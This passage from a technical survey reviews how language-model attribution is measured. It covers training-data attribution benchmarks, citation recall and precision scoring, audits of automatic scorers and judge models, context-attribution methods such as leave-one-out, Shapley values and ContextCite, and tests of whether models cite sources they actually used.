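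The figures for the small models are based on few questions. Judging by the size of the training set, about 275 questions were held back, and Pythia-1B gave the planted false answer to only 9% of them, or about 25. Llama-3.1-8B gave it to 44%.

### Repeated facts and diluted evidence

FTRACE and DATE-LM differ in their documents, questions and facts, so their opposite results for BM25 are hard to explain. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced CATT, a benchmark that changes one property at a time. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented facts. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value, and the documents present it in styles such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues. For instance, a suitcase with a red strap might go to the Birch queue, and the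 test question would ask about a "valise" with a new combination of properties.

The gradient methods scored much lower when the training data repeated a fact. Yu and colleagues scored each method by the share of a fact's N documents that it ranked in its top N. When they raised the number of documents per function from 1 to 50, the score of TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors about other functions, worded like the test question, lowered TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, which ranks documents by word overlap, did well throughout because the function's unique name appears in both the question and the correct documents. Inventing facts can therefore make the correct documents easier to find by word overlap alone.

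Yu and colleagues traced the failures to individual words. Only a few words in a document carry the fact, and the usual score averages over all of them. The standard loss makes this worse. Its gradient for a word that the model predicts with probability p is

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

Once a model has learned a fact well, it assigns a probability p close to 1 to the words that express the fact. The gradients for these words are scaled by 1 − p, so at p = 0.99 only a hundredth is left. These words can then contribute least to the score, even though they are the most important ones.

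The remedy is to use the loss on the right, which lacks this factor, and average only the ten highest-scoring words. In one setting with distractors, Grad Dot originally found 1% of the correct documents. Changing the loss raised this to 35%, keeping only the top ten words raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

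It is unclear how far these gains carry over to ordinary training. The collections in CATT have at most a few thousand documents, and training on them lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. The size of the collection being searched can also change the result on its own. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each question came with 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

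### Whether the labelled document caused the answer

The labels in DATE-LM, CATT and FakeWiki record which documents contain a fact or a swap, not which documents caused a particular answer.

Removing documents and retraining is a more direct test, and it can reverse the ranking. On FTRACE, LESS found only 4 to 17% of the labelled examples, far fewer than BM25. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the models did worse without LESS's examples than without BM25's. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the questions correctly after the LESS removals and 39% after the BM25 removals. Chang and colleagues found a similar reversal between BM25 and TrackStar, both on Wikipedia sentences and in their search of 365 million web passages.

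The removal experiments in DATE-LM are a reason for the same caution. Rep Sim and Grad Sim found equally many of the labelled examples on Llama-3.1-8B, but after retraining without the examples each method chose, 20% of the false answers remained for Rep Sim and only 1% for Grad Sim. The labelled examples probably differed greatly in influence. However, some false answers might have disappeared after any retraining, and Jiao and colleagues give no figure for removing random examples.

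Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on FTRACE to see whether their new loss helped outside CATT. With the largest number of documents removed, the new loss increased the fall in accuracy from 8 to 40 points for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the selection of top words together increased the fall from 30 to 46 points. These results are better evidence of influence than the CATT scores because they do not depend on labels.

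In DATE-LM, a correct source does not have to support the claim. For example, a false statement about cheese can count as a correct source for the claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, though it is no evidence of where he died. Jiao and colleagues describe the task as finding supporting evidence, but the swapped examples influence the model by teaching it to write "Canada" for "Italy".

CATT has the opposite problem, because it can count real influence as an error. Each distractor ends in the same value as the correct answer but is about a different function. Training on "The output of g7(12) is v7" could well make the model more likely to complete "The output of f7(12) is" with v7, yet CATT would penalize a method for ranking that distractor highly.

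### Wrong answers

Wrong answers are a further problem, and the benchmarks handle them differently. Li and colleagues score every FakeWiki response against the article behind the question. They do not exclude wrong responses or report how often the nine models answered correctly. If a model names the wrong designer for the fictional bridge, the article does not support its claim, but a method that matches the question's topic can still get full marks for finding the article. ScoringModel scored between 76.5 and 78.2% on original questions for all nine models, although such different models probably did not learn the articles equally well.

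Some wrong answers in FakeWiki may come from anti-documents. Li and colleagues say the training text includes the altered copies, and some anti-documents contain changed facts. If a model learned a false name from one of them, that anti-document would be the true source, but a method that returned it would lose points.

Jiao and colleagues trace an answer only if the model gives the planted false entity in all five runs. This removes accidental errors but limits the test to facts the model learned firmly. In CATT, Yu and colleagues trace the correct answer whether or not the model would give it, and they report accuracy separately. Without distractors, the models answered every function question correctly once each function had at least five documents. On the queue rules, accuracy with three documents per rule was only 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the tracing scores are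 for rules the model had not learned.

When a benchmark uses real facts, the reference answer may also not be the only correct one. Chang and colleagues traced the 1,592 answers that their largest model got wrong according to T-REx, and TrackStar found supporting passages for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were true. For example, T-REx lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian but the model called him an actor, and the top passage from the training data describes him as a British actor, director and writer.

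## Scoring whether a cited source supports the claim

When a model answers from the web or a large library, nobody has a complete list of the passages that support each statement. Benchmarks therefore can't use filtered recall, which compares cited document IDs with such a list. Instead, they have to compare each cited passage with the statement it is meant to support, and most use software to do this. The score then depends on both the model that wrote the citations and the program that checked them.

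### Recall, precision and F1

The standard definitions come from ALCE (Gao et al.). ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement, allows up to three citations per statement, and divides the sources into 100-word passages, which are short enough for a person to check.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. For a statement s,

recall(s) = 1 if the passages cited for s, read together, support s; otherwise 0.

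A statement without citations gets 0, and the answer's recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to the support. A citation c can score 1 only if the passages cited for its statement support it when read together. It must also meet at least one of two conditions:

- Passage c supports the statement on its own.
- Without c, the other cited passages no longer support the statement.

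Every other citation scores 0, and the answer's precision is the average over its citations. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two scores in their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an answer has four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited passages | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
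|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Yes, because passage 1 does | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | No | None |
| 3 | None | No | None |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | Yes, but only together | 4 and 5 |

Passage 2 scores 0 because it does not support statement 1 and passage 1 is enough without it. Passages 4 and 5 resemble the two documents about Kinshasa and the coup. Neither is enough alone, but removing either leaves statement 4 unsupported, so both count. Recall is 2/4 = 0.5, precision is 3/5 = 0.6, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

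A model loses no precision for citing two passages that each fully support a statement. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. However, the rule treats partial support inconsistently. If the model also cited a sixth passage that supports all of statement 4, passages 4 and 5 would no longer be necessary and both would score 0. Precision would fall from 3/5 to 2/6, although the reader would have better evidence. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar case in which ALCE counts a reasonable citation as redundant because it supports only one of the two claims in a sentence. *ALiiCE* instead splits each sentence into its separate claims and scores the citations for each.

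A model can also get almost perfect citation recall and precision with a useless answer, by copying the first passage it finds and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore score fluency and correctness as well. The copied passage scores badly on fluency because it is much longer than a human answer.

Developers can also use these scores to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each ambiguous factual question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as scored automatically. Average recall rose by 11 points to 84.8% and precision by 9 points to 81.6%, while correctness hardly changed. Human raters also judged the citations better, so the gain did not come only from exploiting the automatic checker's mistakes.

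### How software decides support

The simplest check counts shared words. A common formula, the Jaccard score, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. It takes little compute, but it can easily give a high score to an unsupported claim. For example, if the source dates a coup to 28 March 2004 and the claim dates it to 28 March 2005, nearly all the words match.

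Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of the texts, as retrievers such as Dragon do. This recognizes paraphrases, but it can also give a high score to two sentences on the same topic when one does not support the other. BERTScore applies the comparison to individual words, matching each word in one text with the most similar word in the other.

The entailment model in ALCE, called TRUE, has 11 billion parameters. Many other entailment models were trained on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, or FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. Checkers such as MiniCheck are trained for the narrower task of checking a claim against a document. A judge model needs no special training, because the researcher describes the task in a prompt and asks for a verdict or score.

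### An audit of eight scorers

Researchers often use these scoring methods interchangeably. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. It ran eight automatic scorers on statements that humans had labelled as supported or unsupported. The main test used 1,610 statements from four datasets, and a fifth dataset, HAGRID, added 2,150.

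Each scorer was evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen supported statement higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. Suppose three supported statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", but ALCE's recall does, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still give misleading recall figures if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

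| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet embeddings | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Word overlap plus MiniLM | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
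| Entailment model (MNLI) | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| Entailment model (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The MNLI entailment model scored highest on the short claims of AttributedQA, at 0.904, but close to chance on the long answers of LFQA, at 0.531. BERTScore ranked second to last on AttributedQA and first on LFQA. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.64 between the two datasets. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this, because a harder dataset would lower every score without reversing the order.

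The length of the evidence may explain part of the reversal. Evidence averages 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA, and an entailment model trained on short texts may fail when it has to gather support from many sentences. In HAGRID, where the answers are long but the cited quotations are short, the MNLI model again scored best. But doubling the amount of text it could read at once did not help on LFQA, and among statements with evidence of similar length, it still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and only 0.597 on ExpertQA. The other entailment model and MiniCheck did much better on LFQA, so the failure there is specific to the MNLI model rather than common to entailment scoring.

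Word overlap did surprisingly well on LFQA, which suggests that many unsupported statements there differ from the evidence in wording as well as content. It fails when unsupported statements are worded like the evidence. On VitaminC, which has short claims with small edits that can change whether the evidence supports them, word overlap scored 0.619 and BERTScore 0.596, compared with 0.894 for the FEVER model.

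### What a wrong choice of scorer costs

A researcher with a new dataset and no human labels might choose the scorer with the best average on older datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by leaving out one of the four main datasets at a time, choosing the best scorer on the other three, and applying it to the one left out. The regret is the difference between the best AUROC on that dataset and the AUROC of the chosen scorer. The scores in the table give these results:

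| Dataset left out | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average regret is 0.172. Using the MNLI model on every dataset would have lowered it to about 0.11, despite that model's failure on LFQA. Using MiniCheck on every dataset would have lowered it to 0.044, but a researcher would have needed the results from all four datasets to know that. More than half of the total regret comes from LFQA alone, so the average might be quite different with other datasets.

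MiniCheck still looks like a reasonable default. Ding and colleagues repeated the audit on eight further datasets with 7,336 claim-document pairs. MiniCheck was best on four of them, and using it on all eight gave an average regret of 0.015. The MNLI model's performance ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the new dataset by hand and using it to choose the scorer, which is safer than relying on any default.

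A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also tested on a sample from the four main datasets. It scored well above chance on all of them, with 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. It far outperformed the automatic scorers on ExpertQA, where the best of them reached 0.618. But it cost about 100 times as much as they did and gave no usable score for 72 of the 480 statements. If those statements were the difficult ones, the judge's scores are too high.

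### When judge models agree with each other

Two judge models that agree can seem to make human labels unnecessary. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 statements and compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each accept half of the statements at random, they will agree on about 50%. Agreement on 90% would then give a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

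The two models agreed with each other (kappa 0.832) much more than with the human labels (about 0.47). On AttributedQA they matched the human label for 93% and 88% of statements, but on ExpertQA for only 58% and 63%. On Stanford-GenSearch they agreed with each other especially often (0.90) but still differed from the humans. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Human labels also contain errors, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou found for summaries, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the models or the human labels were wrong.

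Agreement was higher on the short clinical quotations in *Verifiable by Construction*, where kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair of raters, counting the judge as a rater. On longer research reports, Hwang and colleagues found that the judge and human researchers agreed on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim in only 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Agreement rose to 75% after Hwang and colleagues dropped one system whose claims were often hard to interpret.

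A judge's verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists earlier findings that judges favour their own output, are influenced by a text's length and give inconsistent answers to the same question.

### Test cases built from a database

Hu, Chen and colleagues built CAQA, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, to test judges on cases with known verdicts. They generated its 161,174 cases from Freebase, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

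They started from existing questions with known answers and found the facts in the database that lead to each answer. They made many questions harder by adding another fact or condition. Then they altered the facts to produce four types of case:

- In a supportive case they keep all the facts.
- In a partially supportive case they delete some of the facts needed to reach the answer.
- In a contradictory case they replace the answer with something else of the same type.
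- In an irrelevant case they use facts of a similar structure that have nothing to do with the answer.

Finally, ChatGPT turned the facts into ordinary text. In an example of partial support, the answer says that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text says only that Ledger was in the film.

Judges had the most trouble recognizing partial support. Among judges given no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score (a measure of how well a judge identifies one type of case) of 0.456 for partial support and 0.771 for full support. Judges often accepted a text because it shared keywords with the claim. In one case, they accepted a text that only named a video game's designer as support for a claim about the game's soundtrack. Judges also had difficulty with chains of facts. GPT-4's overall score was 0.685 when one citation was enough and 0.451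 when it had to connect several. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may do considerably better.

Training on CAQA raised the F1 of small open models above 0.9 on every type, but the models seem to have partly learned how the cases were made. On 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE, one of these models, Vicuna-13B, scored only 0.38 overall, compared with 0.93 on CAQA. A test on 200 partially supportive cases also suggests this. Human annotators judged that the citations supported 58% of the individual facts in the answers, while three of the trained models accepted only 18 or 19%. GPT-4 accepted too many, at 84%.

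Hu and colleagues also labelled 300 cases by hand and scored the judges against both the human and the automatic labels. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the automatic labels rank the judges much as human labels do. However, the correlation could be high even if a fair number of individual labels were wrong.

### Strict and lenient judges

CAQA's texts are short and artificial. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, a long report with real web sources. The report covers subjects from beekeeping to black holes and contains 624 claim-citation pairs. Leung and colleagues altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect.

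For each pair of claim and source, a judge decides whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. For example, one claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is relevant but does not support the claim. Six models first voted on the correct label for each of the 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer then checked every vote and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed.

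The eight judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, too close together to rank. Their costs differed by a factor of 49, and the more expensive models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on support, while the much cheaper GPT-5-mini had the highest on relevance, at 0.908. Both were among the six models that voted on the labels, which may have helped them. On the disputed cases, where the human reviewer's decision mattered most, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Opus 4.6 on support (0.780 against 0.672).

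Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. According to the human-reviewed labels, the sources supported 18.4% of the claims, or about 115. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of these and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, yet their F1 scores were 0.671 and 0.649. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini also accepted about 70 unsupported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12. A developer would therefore measure a support rate of about 26% with GPT-5.4-mini and 12% with GPT-OSS-120B for the same report.

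Leung and colleagues conclude that rejecting good citations is the main problem, whereas Hwang and colleagues found the opposite. Whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient probably depends on the judge, the prompt and the material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, the judges differed in strictness even on the same claims, and Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. Systems can therefore be compared meaningfully only if one judge scores all of them with the same instructions.

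### Judging more than support

A citation can support a claim and still be a poor choice. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statement about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book is available. An entailment model gives this citation a full score because it compares the claim only with the cited passage. It also penalizes sentences that need no source, such as one that repeats the user's question or draws a conclusion from the previous sentence.

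Xu and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,200 answers by four models. Three human annotators judged each statement, first deciding where it came from. For the 87% of statements that came from the retrieved passages, they then listed the citations they would add or delete and rated the existing ones from 1 to 5. The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o follow similar steps.

These are the correlations between several automatic scores and the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect:

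| Automatic score | Per statement | Per answer |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE-style recall with an entailment model | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| Recall with partial credit, judged by GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from using a stronger model, since GPT-4o already reached 0.607 without the new procedure. CiteEval-Auto also has the advantage of receiving the same rating guidelines as the annotators. The results show that it predicts ratings made under those guidelines, which weigh redundancy and credibility as well as support, but not that it is better at judging support alone.

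How a benchmark treats uncited statements can change how models rank. Statement 3 in the earlier example has no citation. If a benchmark ignores it, recall rises from 2/4 to 2/3 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.63. Xu and colleagues report scores both ways. Llama-3-70b scores higher than GPT-4o when uncited statements are counted (0.909 against 0.898), but GPT-4o scores higher when they are ignored (0.949 against 0.926). GPT-4o leaves more of its statements uncited, but its citations are slightly better.

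### Sentences, paragraphs and documents

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Schreieder and colleagues found document citations in 43% of the studies they surveyed, paragraph citations in 40% and sentence citations in 12%. Shorter units seem easier for a reader to check, but they make it easier to miss part of the evidence. For example, one sentence might introduce a person and a later one explain how he was related to somebody else. Citing only the first sentence would leave out the relationship, while citing the paragraph would include both.

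In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the size of the blocks a model can cite affects its citation scores. They gave four open models 585 questions with complete source documents. They divided the same text into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and a judge model scored the citations. Because larger blocks contain more evidence, Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar total amounts of cited text.

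The best block size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, and in 12 of them it was four or eight sentences. For Llama-3.3-70B statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with blocks of eight. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. Block size also changed the ranking of the models. For statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher with two-sentence blocks (0.536) than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.398) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.393). With four-sentence blocks, both larger models scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model.

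Part of this effect comes from the scoring. Precision in this study is the share of cited blocks that contain anything relevant. If a model cites eight sentences separately and three are relevant, precision is 3/8, but if it cites the same eight as one block, precision is 1. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which depends on all the cited text together, usually fell at the largest block size, so the scoring cannot explain the whole pattern. This is good evidence that very large blocks cause problems of their own, but it does not show how much of the gain from single sentences to medium-sized blocks is real.

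The comparison may also involve different kinds of statements for each block size. With blocks of eight sentences, every statement that cites a single block is in the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences. With single sentences, a statement is in that group only if the model cites at least eight of them, which it probably does mainly for broad or difficult claims. For Llama-3.3-70B, the group had 1,077 statements with blocks of eight and 339 with single sentences. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the best block size for each type of task on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, without matching the amount of cited text. F1 rose by 16 to 30% over single sentences, much less than the 79% for Llama-3.3-70B in the matched comparison.

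Long units also cause a problem when an entailment model does the scoring. *ALiiCE* describes cases where the cited passages are together too long for the model, so it may miss evidence at the end. A benchmark can then mark a supported statement as unsupported.

The best citation length for human readers is also unclear. When Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences to judge a claim. With citations of 16 sentences or more, they spent their effort looking for the relevant part. They did not measure how long checking took or how often readers judged claims correctly.

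## Scoring whether a source influenced the answer

A judge model can read a source to check whether it supports the answer, but the source's influence depends on the model that wrote the answer. Researchers usually measure influence by changing the prompt, running that model again and recording any change in the answer.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest measure is leave-one-out. A researcher deletes one source from the prompt and calculates how much less probable the original answer becomes. The score of source s is

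leave-one-out(s) = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A score of 0.7 means that deleting the source roughly halves this probability.

Leave-one-out can miss an important source if the prompt contains a copy of it. Suppose a search returns the same news report from two websites. The model has about a 90% chance of giving its answer with either copy or both (log-probability −0.1), and about a 2% chance with neither (−4.0). Deleting one copy doesn't change the probability, so each copy scores 0, although the answer depends almost entirely on the report.

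The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit between the two copies of the report. A document's Shapley value is the amount it raises the log-probability when documents are added to an empty prompt one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever copy is added first raises the log-probability by 3.9, and the other has no effect. Each copy therefore scores (3.9 + 0) / 2 = 1.95, and the two scores add up to the report's total effect.

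Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0 means that the user could delete this copy and get the same answer. The 1.95 is this copy's share of the two copies' combined effect. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs the first number, but someone using it to trace a false claim to its origin might wrongly rule out both copies.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of documents. With 20 documents there are more than a million combinations, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

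### Cheaper estimates

ContextCite usually treats each sentence of the prompt as a source. It keeps or deletes each one at random with equal probability, records the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. Then it fits the model

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where xᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero.

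This penalty makes so few runs sufficient. In one example, *ContextCite* scores 98 sentences from 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but LASSO can find the important ones if the answer depends on only a few sentences.

The linear form causes errors when sources repeat each other. When the model is fitted without the penalty to all four combinations of the two news reports, it gives both copies the same weight. It then predicts that deleting one copy would lower the answer's probability from 98% to 67%, when the probability actually stays at 90%. *ContextCite* acknowledges this weakness and suggests testing the fitted model on extra deletions before trusting its scores.

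Leave-one-out needs one run for each source plus one for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts to reduce this cost:

- Deleting a passage does not affect the model's calculations for the text before it, so AttriBoT stores and reuses them. In theory this saves about half the work.
- It can delete whole paragraphs first, keep the few with the largest effect, and test single sentences only within those.
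- A smaller model from the same family can calculate the scores for the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. The smaller model may introduce errors because it usually stores fewer facts, so it may need a document that the larger model would not need.

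The comparison below includes two other methods. TracLLM divides the prompt into halves, keeps the parts with the highest scores, and divides those again until it reaches single passages. A passage's score is either twice its leave-one-out score or its effect when it is the only text in the prompt, whichever is larger. Each copy of the news report would therefore score 3.9. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer's words with those of the words in the prompt, and divides the credit among the closest matches, without deleting any text. Despite the name, its scores are not the Shapley values calculated above.

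### Grading the estimates

*ContextCite* uses two scores to grade influence methods. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k sources with the highest scores are missing:

top-k drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except the top k).

A larger drop is better. When k is 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, because it tries deleting each source on its own. But when k is 2, leave-one-out can fail badly. If the two copies of the news report are in a prompt with eight irrelevant documents, leave-one-out gives all ten a score of 0, so it has only a 1 in 45 chance of picking both copies. Shapley values rank the copies first and get the full drop of 3.9.

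The linear datamodeling score tests all of a method's scores, including the low ones. A researcher deletes random sets of sources and, after each deletion, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The metric is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. For the two copies alone, the Shapley values sum to 3.9 with both, 1.95 with one and 0 with neither. Their linear datamodeling score is 0.82 rather than 1 because the actual probability is the same with one copy as with two.

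On three datasets, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. Attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so its results on one model may not hold for another.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Scores can also mislead when one claim in an answer follows from an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", a test of the second sentence leaves the first in place, so the passage that gave the birth year may score close to zero for the age, although the age depends on it.

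### Citations of sources the model did not use

A model's own citations are also attributions, and researchers can test whether they match the sources the model used. No test is needed when a separate search adds the citations to a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, whether the model answered from memory or from passages it had read. Any match between such a citation and a source that influenced the answer is a coincidence.

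A model that cites sources as it writes could in principle cite the ones it used. Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents, does this on real search engine queries. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. Among new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

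In Khan and Bhuyan's version of the test, a much smaller Qwen2.5 model cited the altered passage in only 14% of cases. They used the same dataset and again planted the words in relevant but uncited passages. The same prompt without the planted words produced no such citations, so the control cannot explain the gap. The citation format may partly explain it. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original citation to cite the altered document.

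The control matters for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted any citation of the altered passage, and found one in 79 to 90% of answers. But in the control, without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because they had selected these passages for being cited. When they counted only citations of the planted claim, the rate was 11 to 20%.

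They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Two of the agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model. The third did so slightly more often on all four datasets, but the difference was clear only on web pages, where its rate was 5.9% and the original model's was 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan could have detected changes of about seven percentage points, so a small improvement is still possible. The result makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

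The planting test has a second interpretation, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The altered passage now contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages may cite that passage simply because it is following the instruction.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by removing information instead of adding it. The researchers replace a value with a different one in every passage that contains it. If the model still gives the original value, that value must have come from memory, and no passage can support the claim. Models usually followed the altered passages. But when the four models with at least 3 billion parameters answered from memory, they attached a citation to 187 of 199 claims, about as often as when they answered from the passages. If the passages had agreed with the model's memory, these citations would have been post-rationalized.

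In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document. They copied the model's internal activations from one run to the other at chosen points and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The activation at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was the same in both runs. The activation at the answer was not among the most important. This suggests that the model cites a document partly because the document mentions the same thing as the question, and that this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer. The experiment used short factual questions and one model, so other models may cite differently.

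### When the model already knows the answer

*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the known evidence, and whether deleting a source changes the answer or its citations. Deletion tests are hard to interpret when the model has in-weight knowledge (relevant facts it learned in training), because that knowledge remains after a passage is deleted from the prompt.

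If a model can state without any documents that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, document 2 in the example about the coup may get a score near zero, just like an irrelevant document. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant to the answer or that it is relevant but the model did not need it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) built the WMDP-Cyber++ benchmark to study this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six text segments. Three segments come from a collection the researchers later used to train the models, and three from a collection they held out. From each collection, a search program found ten candidates, and GPT-4o picked the three most relevant. The researchers shuffled the six segments and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document, keeping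 track of where each part came from.

The extra training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any segments from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues score the methods by whether the model picks the right answer, instead of by the probability of its original answer. For the k segments that a method ranks highest, they define

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no segments) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with no segments),

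necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with no segments).

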